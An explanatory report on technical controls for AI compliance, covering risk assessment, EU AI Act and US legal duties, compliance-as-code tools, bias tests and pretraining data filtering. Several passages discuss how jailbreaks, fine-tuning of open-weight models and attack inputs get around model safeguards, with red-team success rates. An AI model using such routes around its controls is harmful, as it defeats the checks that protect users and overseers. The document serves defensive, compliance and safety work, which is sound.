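# Technical controls for AI compliance during training and use, and how they relate to risk assessment

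## Controls, risk assessments and the basic terms

Technical controls for AI compliance are measures that developers build into an AI model, or place around it, so that its behaviour complies with the law and the developer's own policies. Some work during training, when the developer shapes what the model learns and how it tends to respond. Others, such as input and output filters, monitoring and access limits, work while people are using the model. Before release, the developer also carries out a risk assessment, a structured judgement of what harm the model could cause, how likely and severe that harm is, and whether it is acceptable. The developer uses the assessment to decide which controls the model needs, and then has to judge the risk that remains with those controls working.

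### How developers make a model

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the fixed plan of calculation that uses them. Each weight sets how strongly one unit in the network affects another. Training means adjusting the weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, including by removing duplicates and harmful content. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. For text, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training software adjusts the weights when the prediction is inaccurate. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal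 of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards some and penalises others, adjusting the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

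Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer from a user's text. It does not change the model's weights, so conversations affect the model only if the developer later trains on records of them.

People rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The distinction matters because different companies often supply the model and the system, but legal texts draw it loosely. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found about twice as many definitions of systems as of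 models. They propose a distinction that engineers can apply, in which a model is the trained parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) and their architecture. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that connects them. This is a research proposal and covers only neural networks, but it fits how the European Commission treats AI agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has an interface.

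### What counts as a control

A control is a technical measure that changes or limits what a model does. Developers also call such measures safeguards or mitigations. Risk managers use the term much more broadly. One definition in *security control and privacy control*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers any process, policy, device or practice that modifies risk, which would include staff training. The narrower sense is closer to NIST's *technical controls*, which an information system carries out through its hardware, software or firmware, than to its *Operational Controls*, which people carry out.

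Documentation is not a technical control in the narrower sense, although not every author would agree. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) lists 39 measures for avoiding compliance failures and labels 22 of them technical, including data cards and model cards, which describe a model's training data, test results and known limits. These documents are useful evidence for a risk assessment, but they don't change the model's behavior. If a model gives bad medical advice in some share of tests, reporting this in a model card doesn't make the bad advice less frequent.

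Contracts are similar, in that a term of use forbidding fraud does not stop the model from drafting a fraudulent email. If the provider's software detects the breach and suspends the account, the software is the control, and the contract gives the provider the right to suspend the account.

Staff procedures are harder to separate from technical controls because many measures combine software with people. In one common arrangement, a classifier (a model that labels text as harmful or harmless) flags conversations for an employee to review. According to NIST's glossary, the agency's main catalogue of controls dropped the old categories because it is not always clear where a given control belongs. In practice, the software and the human review can be assessed separately. Engineers can measure what share of the harmful conversations in a fixed test set the classifier catches. The reviewer's performance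 depends on workload, training and working hours, so assessing it requires different evidence.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms that operate at inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement. One of the monitoring mechanisms counts the text that each request consumes. This record does not restrict anyone until something acts on it, such as a rate limit that cuts off an account sending thousands of requests an hour.

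### Training-stage and inference-stage controls

A training-stage control changes the model's weights, either through the data or through the training itself. An inference-stage control acts while the model is in use, without changing its weights.

Classifying controls by when they are applied is less reliable than using this test. Developers keep updating models after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions further fine-tuning and access to external databases of recent facts as two common ways to do so. A developer may introduce both on the same day, but only the fine-tuning changes the weights. Filtering the training data happens before the model has learned any weights, but it is still a training-stage control because it alters the weights the model ends up with.

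Some measures look as if they could go either way.

**A system prompt** is an inference-stage control, a standing instruction that the system places ahead of the user's messages, such as "answer only questions about this bank's products". Sun and colleagues class a stored system prompt as a possible core component of the system, but not of the model, because it does not consist of parameters. It can change the model's behaviour greatly, but the model behaves as it did before once the prompt is deleted.

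A **retrieval database** is a collection of documents that software searches for passages to add to the model's input. Restricting its contents is also an inference-stage control, because the database holds data rather than trained parameters. However, removing a document from the database does not remove the same facts from a model that learned them in training.

**A customer's fine-tuning** changes the weights, so it counts as training under the test, even though it happens after release and the original developer may not be involved. Some methods freeze the original weights and train a small add-on instead. This also counts as training, because the added numbers enter the model's calculations just as the original weights do. Fine-tuning is a control only when it is used to limit the model's behaviour, and it can also loosen those limits. According to Ansari, it can remove controls inside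 the model, while controls the hosting platform applies from outside may remain.

**A small classifier trained separately** is the case most likely to mislead, because the classifier itself was trained. The test applies to each use of a tool, so the same classifier can serve as either kind of control. When it screens the main model's answers, it is an inference-stage control, because training it did not change the main model's weights. If the developer then uses its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, that use is a training-stage control, because the scores do change the main model's weights.

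Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, gets the controls built into the weights during training but not the filters that run on the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open-weight models also cannot be recalled and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

### Risk before and after controls

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a frequent small harm and a rare large one can both deserve attention. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no controls in place, and residual risk is what remains with the controls working. Residual risk is never zero because, as Tkeshelashvili and Saade put it, no combination of strategies completely removes the possibility of a bad outcome. An assessment therefore needs an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed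 in advance that determines when a risk is low enough to proceed. The AI Act applies the same idea to the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, their residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and providers must test them against measures and thresholds defined beforehand.

A bank's customer chatbot illustrates the cycle. Suppose the bank builds it on an AI company's model and runs it under the bank's own name. Under the AI Act, the AI company is the provider of the model and the bank is the provider of the chatbot. If the bank had bought a finished chatbot and only used it, the bank would be a deployer. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer-service chatbots among the uses that present no particular risk and face few or no rules. The bank still has good reason to assess its chatbot, because a wrong answer about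 fees can cost a customer money.

The figures in this example are invented. The bank expects 10,000 questions about fees each month. It decides in advance to accept at most 20 wrong answers a month, or 0.2%. In a test of 2,000 questions, the chatbot gets 40 wrong, which is 2%, or about 200 a month. As controls, the bank adds a retrieval database holding the current price list and a filter that withholds any answer whose figures do not match the list. When the bank repeats the test, the chatbot gets 3 wrong, which is 0.15%, or about 15 a month.

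That result barely meets the criterion, and luck may explain it. A chatbot with a true error rate of nearly 0.4% would make three errors or fewer in about one in twenty such tests, and it would give customers almost 40 wrong answers a month. A careful bank would allow for this possibility by running a larger test or requiring a lower measured rate before it proceeds, an allowance known as a safety margin.

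The second assessment must also cover risks that the controls have introduced. If the filter withholds one correct answer in twenty, around 500 customers a month will not get an answer they should have had, and some may miss a payment deadline. The bank might loosen the filter, route those customers to a member of staff, or accept the risk. It would need to test the system again after each change.

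The 2% error rate in the example describes the chatbot before the bank added any controls, but after the AI company had fine-tuned the model to answer accurately. The bank's inherent risk is therefore the AI company's residual risk, and the term "inherent" is unclear unless the assessor states which controls the baseline excludes. For training-stage controls, the baseline can be hard to observe because the developer would need to test a version of the model without them.

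### Intended, safe and lawful behaviour

A developer can want a model to do what the developer intends, to be safe in the sense of posing little risk of harm, and to comply with the law. These are different goals, but discussions of compliance tend to treat them as one. Tkeshelashvili and Saade, for example, count any departure from laws, guidance, norms, standards or an organisation's own policies as a compliance failure. This broad definition suits a compliance department, which is responsible for all of these, but it is less suited to testing a model, because an answer can satisfy the company's policy and still break the law.

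The US company Clearview AI, for example, built a facial recognition system trained on up to three billion images. Regulators argued that it violated privacy rights. Clearview replied that the recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of facial data. Sun and colleagues report that the company could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because their privacy laws differ. The system recognised faces as its developer intended everywhere but was lawful only in some places, so testing its accuracy could not have settled whether it complied with the law.

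Safety and legality can also diverge. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. An accurate answer to a laboratory question may add to that risk even if it breaks no law and is what the developer trained the model to give. Conversely, a chatbot that gives harmless and correct answers may be unlawful because of how its developer obtained the training data.

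Italy's data protection authority raised this last problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the collection and processing of personal data used to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the system, while the data may already have been embedded in the model. Neither a notice to users nor an output filter changes the model's weights, and a filter could at most stop some of the data from reaching a user.

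## What the law requires of model behaviour, and how to turn it into tests

AI laws create four kinds of duty relevant to technical controls. A company may have to make its system behave in a certain way, assess risks, document or report what it finds, or let an outsider audit it. A company can meet one of these duties without meeting the others.

| Kind of duty | Examples | Evidence that a company has met it |
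|---|---|---|
| To behave | EU AI Act: accuracy and robustness (Article 15), disclosure and marking (Article 50), ban on intimate imagery (Article 5) | Test results from the system |
| To assess | EU AI Act: bias in data (Article 10), systemic risk (Article 55) | A record of the assessment and of the action that followed |
| To document or report | EU AI Act: training-data summaries (Article 53); California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | The published document, or the report to the authority |
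| To be audited | EU AI Act: outside assessment of some high-risk systems; Illinois's SB 315 | The auditor's findings |

Engineers can check a duty to behave by testing what the system does, but test results are only part of the evidence for the other three duties.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Articles 10 and 15 apply to the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, such a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use, but the law sets no required level. According to activeMind.legal's *Article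 15*, a copy of the legal text, the Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their data sets for biases that could endanger people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

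Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, which amends the Act and postpones the rules for high-risk systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool sold to private employers before 2 December 2027 and never substantially redesigned could therefore stay outside Articles 10 and 15. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, criticises the delay for leaving people without important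 safeguards for longer.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers many systems that are not high-risk. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, chatbots must identify themselves as automated, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. The bank chatbot in the previous section would have to tell customers they are talking to a machine. Providers of generative systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, but the duty applies whether or not a company signs.

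Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models that companies can build into many different products. The Commission's concerns about these models include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, attack it themselves to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Article 55 does not forbid any particular capability, so a provider has to decide which behaviours to test and how much risk to accept. The Code, the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, describes one way to make these decisions.

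### The ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material

From 2 December 2026 the Act also bans certain AI systems that make sexual imagery of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed this ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces it to the Council of the EU and the European Parliament, which both wanted it in the spring of 2026. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X, under a different law, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform.

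The first part of the ban covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second part takes its definition of child sexual abuse material from an earlier EU directive.

A provider breaks the ban if its system's intended purpose is to make the banned material. For any other system, the provider breaks the ban only if two conditions both hold. The material must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about. Two companies could therefore offer the same image model, and only the one without adequate controls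 would break the ban. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, not by using a poorly protected image generator for lawful pictures.

The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, list examples of suitable measures. Data cleaning and refusal training apply during training, while prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection apply at inference. No particular combination is compulsory, but the measures must suit the system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

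The wording is hard to apply to open-weight models because users can fine-tune them to remove their refusals. The provision doesn't specify how much work counts as a significant technical modification. If a short fine-tuning run counts, the developer need not prevent images that only such a run makes possible. If it doesn't, the developer would need controls that still work after fine-tuning. The recitals take account of how a provider distributes its system, including open-source release, but only in relation to corrective measures.

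### Duties in the United States

The main US laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish information and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

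Neither law sets an error rate or refusal rate that a model must meet. But SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold a model that fails a particular test, the state can enforce that promise. A vague framework gives the state much less to enforce, so the law may reward developers for promising little.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

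### Enforcement and the first requests for information

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can request documents, run its own evaluation of a model, demand corrections, restrict the model's availability in the EU and fine the provider. Under the Omnibus it also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, would generally come under the AI Office, while a bank's chatbot built on another company's model would come under a national authority.

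For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, order a company to give it access to the system, and require the company to keep data and documents. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

The Office first used its powers over model providers in August, probably on the 24th. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers and followed the process at first hand, and he quotes the title on the requests. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, an unlikely day for official letters, while the 24th was a Monday. The Office could have sent a second batch on the 29th, but neither account mentions one.

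The requests fell into two groups. One asked about safety and security, including independent outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. It asked for those summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright rules.

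It is less clear whether recipients had to answer. The requests went to providers of models, and the Mondaq article describes such requests as legally binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for ignoring one. But they were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Omnibus rules on AI systems a company may decline a simple request, although any answer it gives must be correct. Requests to model providers fall under a different legal article, so a provider that relied on the word "simple" would be taking a considerable risk.

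To answer the questions about evaluations and monitoring, a provider needs records made before the request arrives. Although it can write a policy in a week, it cannot recreate a test of a model version it no longer runs.

### From a legal duty to a test

Suppose a company is building a tool that recommends job applicants for interview and wants to prepare for Article 10's duty to look for bias. The figures in this example are invented.

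Article 10 concerns the tool's data and does not mention its recommendations, so the company's lawyers and engineers first write a behaviour rule, a plain statement of what the tool should do. Under their rule, the tool must not recommend applicants of one sex at a much lower rate than applicants of the other sex for the same job. In writing it, they made choices that the law left open, including applying the rule to recommendations and covering sex but not age or ethnicity.

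"Much lower" needs a metric and a threshold. The company uses the four-fifths rule, which US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, adopted in 1978. The rule compares each group's selection rate (the number of people selected divided by the number who applied) with the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as a warning of discrimination.

For the test set, the company takes 400 applications that it did not use in training, half from women and half from men. The tool recommends 90 women, or 45%, and 120 men, or 60%:

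0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

The tool fails. To pass while still recommending 60% of the men, it would have to recommend at least 48% of the women, which is 96 women instead of 90.

The company now needs a control. One option is to reweight the training examples so that sex and outcome are no longer linked in the data. Each example receives this weight:

weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) ÷ share of examples with both

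Suppose half the past applicants were women and employers hired half of all applicants. If hiring were unrelated to sex, hired women would make up 25% of the data. If they make up only 20%, each hired woman's record gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 1.25. Hired men then make up 30%, so each of their records gets a weight of about 0.83. The tool then learns from data in which employers appear to have hired women and men equally often.

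In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a small credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 records. Afterwards, the model's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 0.012, within the researchers' limit of 0.10, and its accuracy was 0.795, above their minimum of 0.70. The data had already failed the check on age, with a ratio of 0.286 against a threshold of 0.50, and the age gap remained because the researchers had adjusted only for sex.

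After reweighting, the hiring company should repeat the test on fresh applications. It should also check that the tool still picks suitable candidates, because a tool that chose people at random would pass the four-fifths rule.

The last step is to store the evidence. A useful record identifies the version of the tool and the exact test set. It also includes the threshold and the reason for choosing it, the result for each group, and what the company did about any failure. Someone who was not involved should be able to tell from the record why the company considered the final result acceptable.

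### Compliance as code

Companies often record this evidence manually in slides and reports, separately from the software that trains the model. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say it may be six months old by the time an auditor asks for it. They propose writing each check in a format that software can run, and they adapt OSCAL for this by adding 16 properties for AI. NIST developed OSCAL for security controls, and the US government requires it for authorising cloud services.

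The design has three layers. A policy file states each check, for example that the ratio between men's and women's rates must be at least 0.8, along with the source of the threshold and the risk it addresses. An evidence layer records the conditions of the training run, including the software versions and a hash of the data, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The enforcement layer calculates the metric and compares it with the threshold. A failed check produces a log entry or a warning, or stops the training run, depending on the policy.

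The credit-scoring results also show that a policy file has to define the outcome and the groups as precisely as the threshold. The paper's results table gives a ratio of 0.818 between men and women in the training data, which passes. Its text gives positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which fails. If "positive" means a bad credit risk, the rates of good outcomes are 64.84% and 72.32%, and the ratio is about 0.90. The lead author founded the company that develops the software, and the team did not test the software on a language model.

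Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, built a similar set of 43 pass-or-fail checks for systems that generate text. Some run before deployment, some decide whether deployment can go ahead, and others run while the system is in use. The checks reflect the division of work between companies, so a business that builds on another company's model checks that the model's training-data summary exists, but documents in detail only the data it controls, such as its own fine-tuning examples.

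The researchers tried the checks on two business systems that human experts had also audited. On a financial advice chatbot, the checks found the same eight problems as the experts. One was that nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks. When the researchers tried 200 attack inputs, 8% of the attempts to obtain prohibited advice succeeded. On a marketing text generator, the checks matched the experts' four findings, including that the output lacked the machine-readable mark that Article 50 requires. With the checks, the chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures.

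The result is encouraging for routine checks, but it covers only two systems, and Paul and Nandy chose the thresholds and interpreted the law themselves. They acknowledge that a pass certifies only what the checks cover. Both papers expected the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026. The rules will now apply later, so companies have more time to try such tools first.

### Choosing a number for "appropriate"

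Paul and Nandy offer a formula for turning an appropriate level of robustness into a number. The threshold is the higher of two figures:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the floor is a minimum from published benchmarks or standards. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks. If the provider tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and accepts a floor of 90%, the threshold is 92%, which is the baseline minus the tolerated drop. If it had claimed only 91%, subtracting 3 points would give 88%, so the floor of 90% would apply.

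A provider can therefore lower its own threshold by claiming less, limited only by the floor, and for many uses nobody has agreed on a floor. The EU is addressing this through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that give providers who follow them a presumption of complying with the law. When Cilla Ugarte and colleagues wrote, the first of these for the AI Act was still out for public comment. Until regulators or courts settle the matter, the threshold remains the provider's own interpretation, but an assessor can challenge the reasoning if the provider records how it chose the threshold.

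The "state of the art" changes over time. An attack test that reflected the best methods in January may omit one that researchers publish in June, so a test plan under Article 55 needs a date, a list of the methods considered and a time for review. For the imagery ban, the recitals require measures that match the state of the art and also demonstrably work, so even the best available filter would be inadequate if testers could easily get around it.

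The words "reliably prevent" are just as difficult. If testers make 3,000 varied attempts to obtain a banned image and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. If users made 100,000 similar attempts a month, they could obtain up to about 100 images. Under the recitals, measures that sufficiently reduce the likelihood would be enough, which suggests that the law does not require a success rate of zero, but the ban itself contains no number. A provider could reasonably set a much stricter limit for child abuse material than for other banned images, and explain why.

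Test sets for child abuse material raise a separate legal problem, because a successful attack creates material that may be illegal to make. According to the recitals, the ban should not prevent red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) when the aim is to check compliance with the ban, but this is tied to defences under national law, which differ between countries. A provider would need legal advice before testing whether its model produces such images. It could begin by checking, without generating an image, whether the model and its filters refuse the requests.

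### When the metric is not the legal test

Passing the four-fifths rule does not make a hiring tool lawful. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which an employer can answer by showing that its selection method is related to the job. The AI Act does not mention the rule. Under EU equality law, a practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it, and a court could find such a disadvantage at a ratio of 0.85.

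The rule also ignores sample size. If the hiring tool had assessed 20 women and 20 men and recommended 9 and 12, the rates would again be 45% and 60%, and the tool would fail. Recommending one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83, and it would pass. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance. If 10,000 people of each sex applied and the tool recommended 49% of the women and 60% of the men, the ratio would be 0.82. The tool would pass even though it recommended about 1,100 fewer women than men, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain.

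Measuring bias in a chatbot's advice is harder because there are no selections to count. Paul and Nandy send the chatbot the same request many times, changing only a detail about the person asking, such as age or income. They then compare eight features of the answers, including how cautious the advice is, how often it hedges and how many figures it gives. In 500 queries, three of the eight varied with the person's background.

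The check passes if no feature shows a statistically significant difference. A company could therefore pass by running very few queries, since a small test often misses a real difference. It could also fail a very large test over differences too slight to affect anyone. A better rule would fix the number of queries in advance and state how large a difference is acceptable. Even then, the eight features would not reveal a chatbot that gives one group worse advice in the same tone.

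Their marketing system shows how much a safety filter's measured performance depends on the test set. The filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of the subtly misleading claims in a set of 150 test inputs. A company could truthfully report the 99.2% figure while its advertisements misled customers.

Some checks cover what the provider has done rather than how the system behaves. *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. The list is useful for finding missing work, but a system with a high error rate could get a yes on both questions because neither covers whether the results were good enough.

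### Conflicting duties

Providers of image generators have to correct misuse they observe, and the recitals suggest that those that run a platform could track and report it, which could mean monitoring users. The amended Act states that EU law on data protection, privacy and confidential communications continues to apply, and the recitals require any tracking of misuse to comply with it in full. A provider can't use the ban as a general reason to store and read everyone's conversations.

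A provider can design for both duties at once. Software could check each image before the user receives it, keep only the cases it flags, delete them after a fixed period and log every time an employee opens one. To test for both duties, the provider would measure how many banned images the software catches and check that it has kept nothing it should have deleted. This design would miss misuse that shows up only across many conversations that look harmless individually. Detecting such misuse requires more data about more people, which the provider would need to justify separately.

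Bias testing raises a similar conflict. To compare how a hiring tool treats ethnic groups, a company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Omnibus extends this permission to other AI systems and models where the use is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply. EDRi argues that the Omnibus weakens or complicates protection of such data.

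Deleting the data behind a bias test weakens the evidence. For systems under its supervision, the AI Office can act for up to five years after an infringement ends, and by then the company may have had to delete the ethnicity data it used. It can keep the totals for each group, the test code and a hash of the data. An auditor could use these to check the arithmetic, and to identify the original file if a copy survived, but could not rerun the test without the data. A company could reduce the problem by asking an independent assessor to observe the test while the data still exists, provided that the assessor never receives or gains access to the data.

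A control can also break the rule it is meant to implement. The hiring company could quickly reach a ratio of 0.8 by setting a lower cut-off score for women, but US law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women in hiring tests. The company's lawyers therefore need to review the proposed control as well as the behaviour rule and the threshold.

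## Controlling what a model learns

The recitals of the AI Omnibus name data cleaning as one way to keep an image generator from making banned images. The same approach can work for other subjects. With data filtering, a developer excludes training material that it does not want the model to learn. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge a model already has. Refusal training only teaches the model to decline certain requests, and the knowledge stays in the weights.

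Suppose a developer does not want its model to explain how to make a virus spread more easily. The developer could filter the relevant papers out of the training data, or train on them and then try to erase what the model learned. Refusal training alone would leave that knowledge in the model, and a jailbreak (an input that gets around a model's controls) might get the model to reveal it.

### How data filtering works

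In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give an unusually detailed account of filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

A developer first has to define the unwanted content. Real instructions for biological weapons would be dangerous to collect, so the researchers instead used 24,453 documents released with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

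The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from those documents. They then searched all the training data for these terms, which was feasible because the search takes little compute. About 92% of documents passed this filter and needed no further check.

A stronger classifier can then assess the meaning of the documents the search flagged, so that a news report isn't treated as hazardous just because it mentions a pathogen. The researchers trained theirs on 198,184 labelled examples. Because it processed only the flagged documents, it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

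The developer then removes or replaces the documents that the filters caught. The researchers' stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, 8.42% of the main training data. Their looser version added the classifier for the final phase of training, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. They replaced the removed documents with others that the word search had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the training data would still contain a similar amount of science.

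Finally, the developer trains the model and compares its harmful and ordinary knowledge with that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The second model gives assessors a baseline without controls, which they often lack, but training it is very expensive for the largest models.

A score above chance on the original WMDP-Bio questions doesn't necessarily show knowledge of the subject, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated knowledge.

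### Choosing a classifier and deciding how much to cut

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of classifier for filtering out such text. At the chosen setting, filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But that advantage was only 8.7 percentage points before filtering, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

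It also showed that a classifier can score well in tests and still fail to keep hazardous knowledge out of the trained model. On the researchers' artificial test documents, the most accurate classifier was a large model prompted with a written definition of harmful content. When they added it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the trained model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones. An assessor should therefore ask for the trained model's results on hazardous questions as well as the filter's accuracy.

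Removing whole documents also discards useful text, because a useful article may contain only one hazardous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. In one version, they let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. In another, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

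The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering still damaged the models' knowledge of biology, but less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

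The placeholder method also made refusal training easier. After the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, the placeholder model refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Filtering for legal reasons

A filter for hazardous knowledge helps a provider meet its duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to mitigate systemic risks. Filters that help meet other duties need different ways of finding the material to remove.

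| What the filter removes | Duty it serves | How it can find the material |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | EU data protection law: have a legal basis for using the data and use no more than necessary | Pattern searches for phone numbers and addresses; classifiers for names |
| Works whose owners have opted out of text and data mining | AI Act, Article 53: have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under EU copyright law | Signals at the source, such as the robots.txt file that tells web crawlers which pages to skip |
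| Data that would make a high-risk system discriminate | AI Act, Article 10, once it applies | Comparison of how the data represents different groups |
| Child sexual abuse material | Criminal law on possession; the AI Act's new ban, from 2 December 2026 | Digital fingerprints of known images; image classifiers |

A copyright filter cannot work from the text alone, because a novel's text doesn't show whether its copyright owner has opted out. The developer has to record the opt-out when it collects the page, but may still collect a copy from another website that doesn't show the opt-out.

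Hazardous knowledge and copyright also call for different evidence. The risk from hazardous knowledge depends on what the trained model can do, so a provider can look for evidence by testing the model. But copying an opted-out novel into the training set may infringe copyright even if the model never repeats a line of it. To show that it respected opt-outs, a provider would need a record of which sources its crawler skipped and when it checked them, and testing the model could not replace that record.

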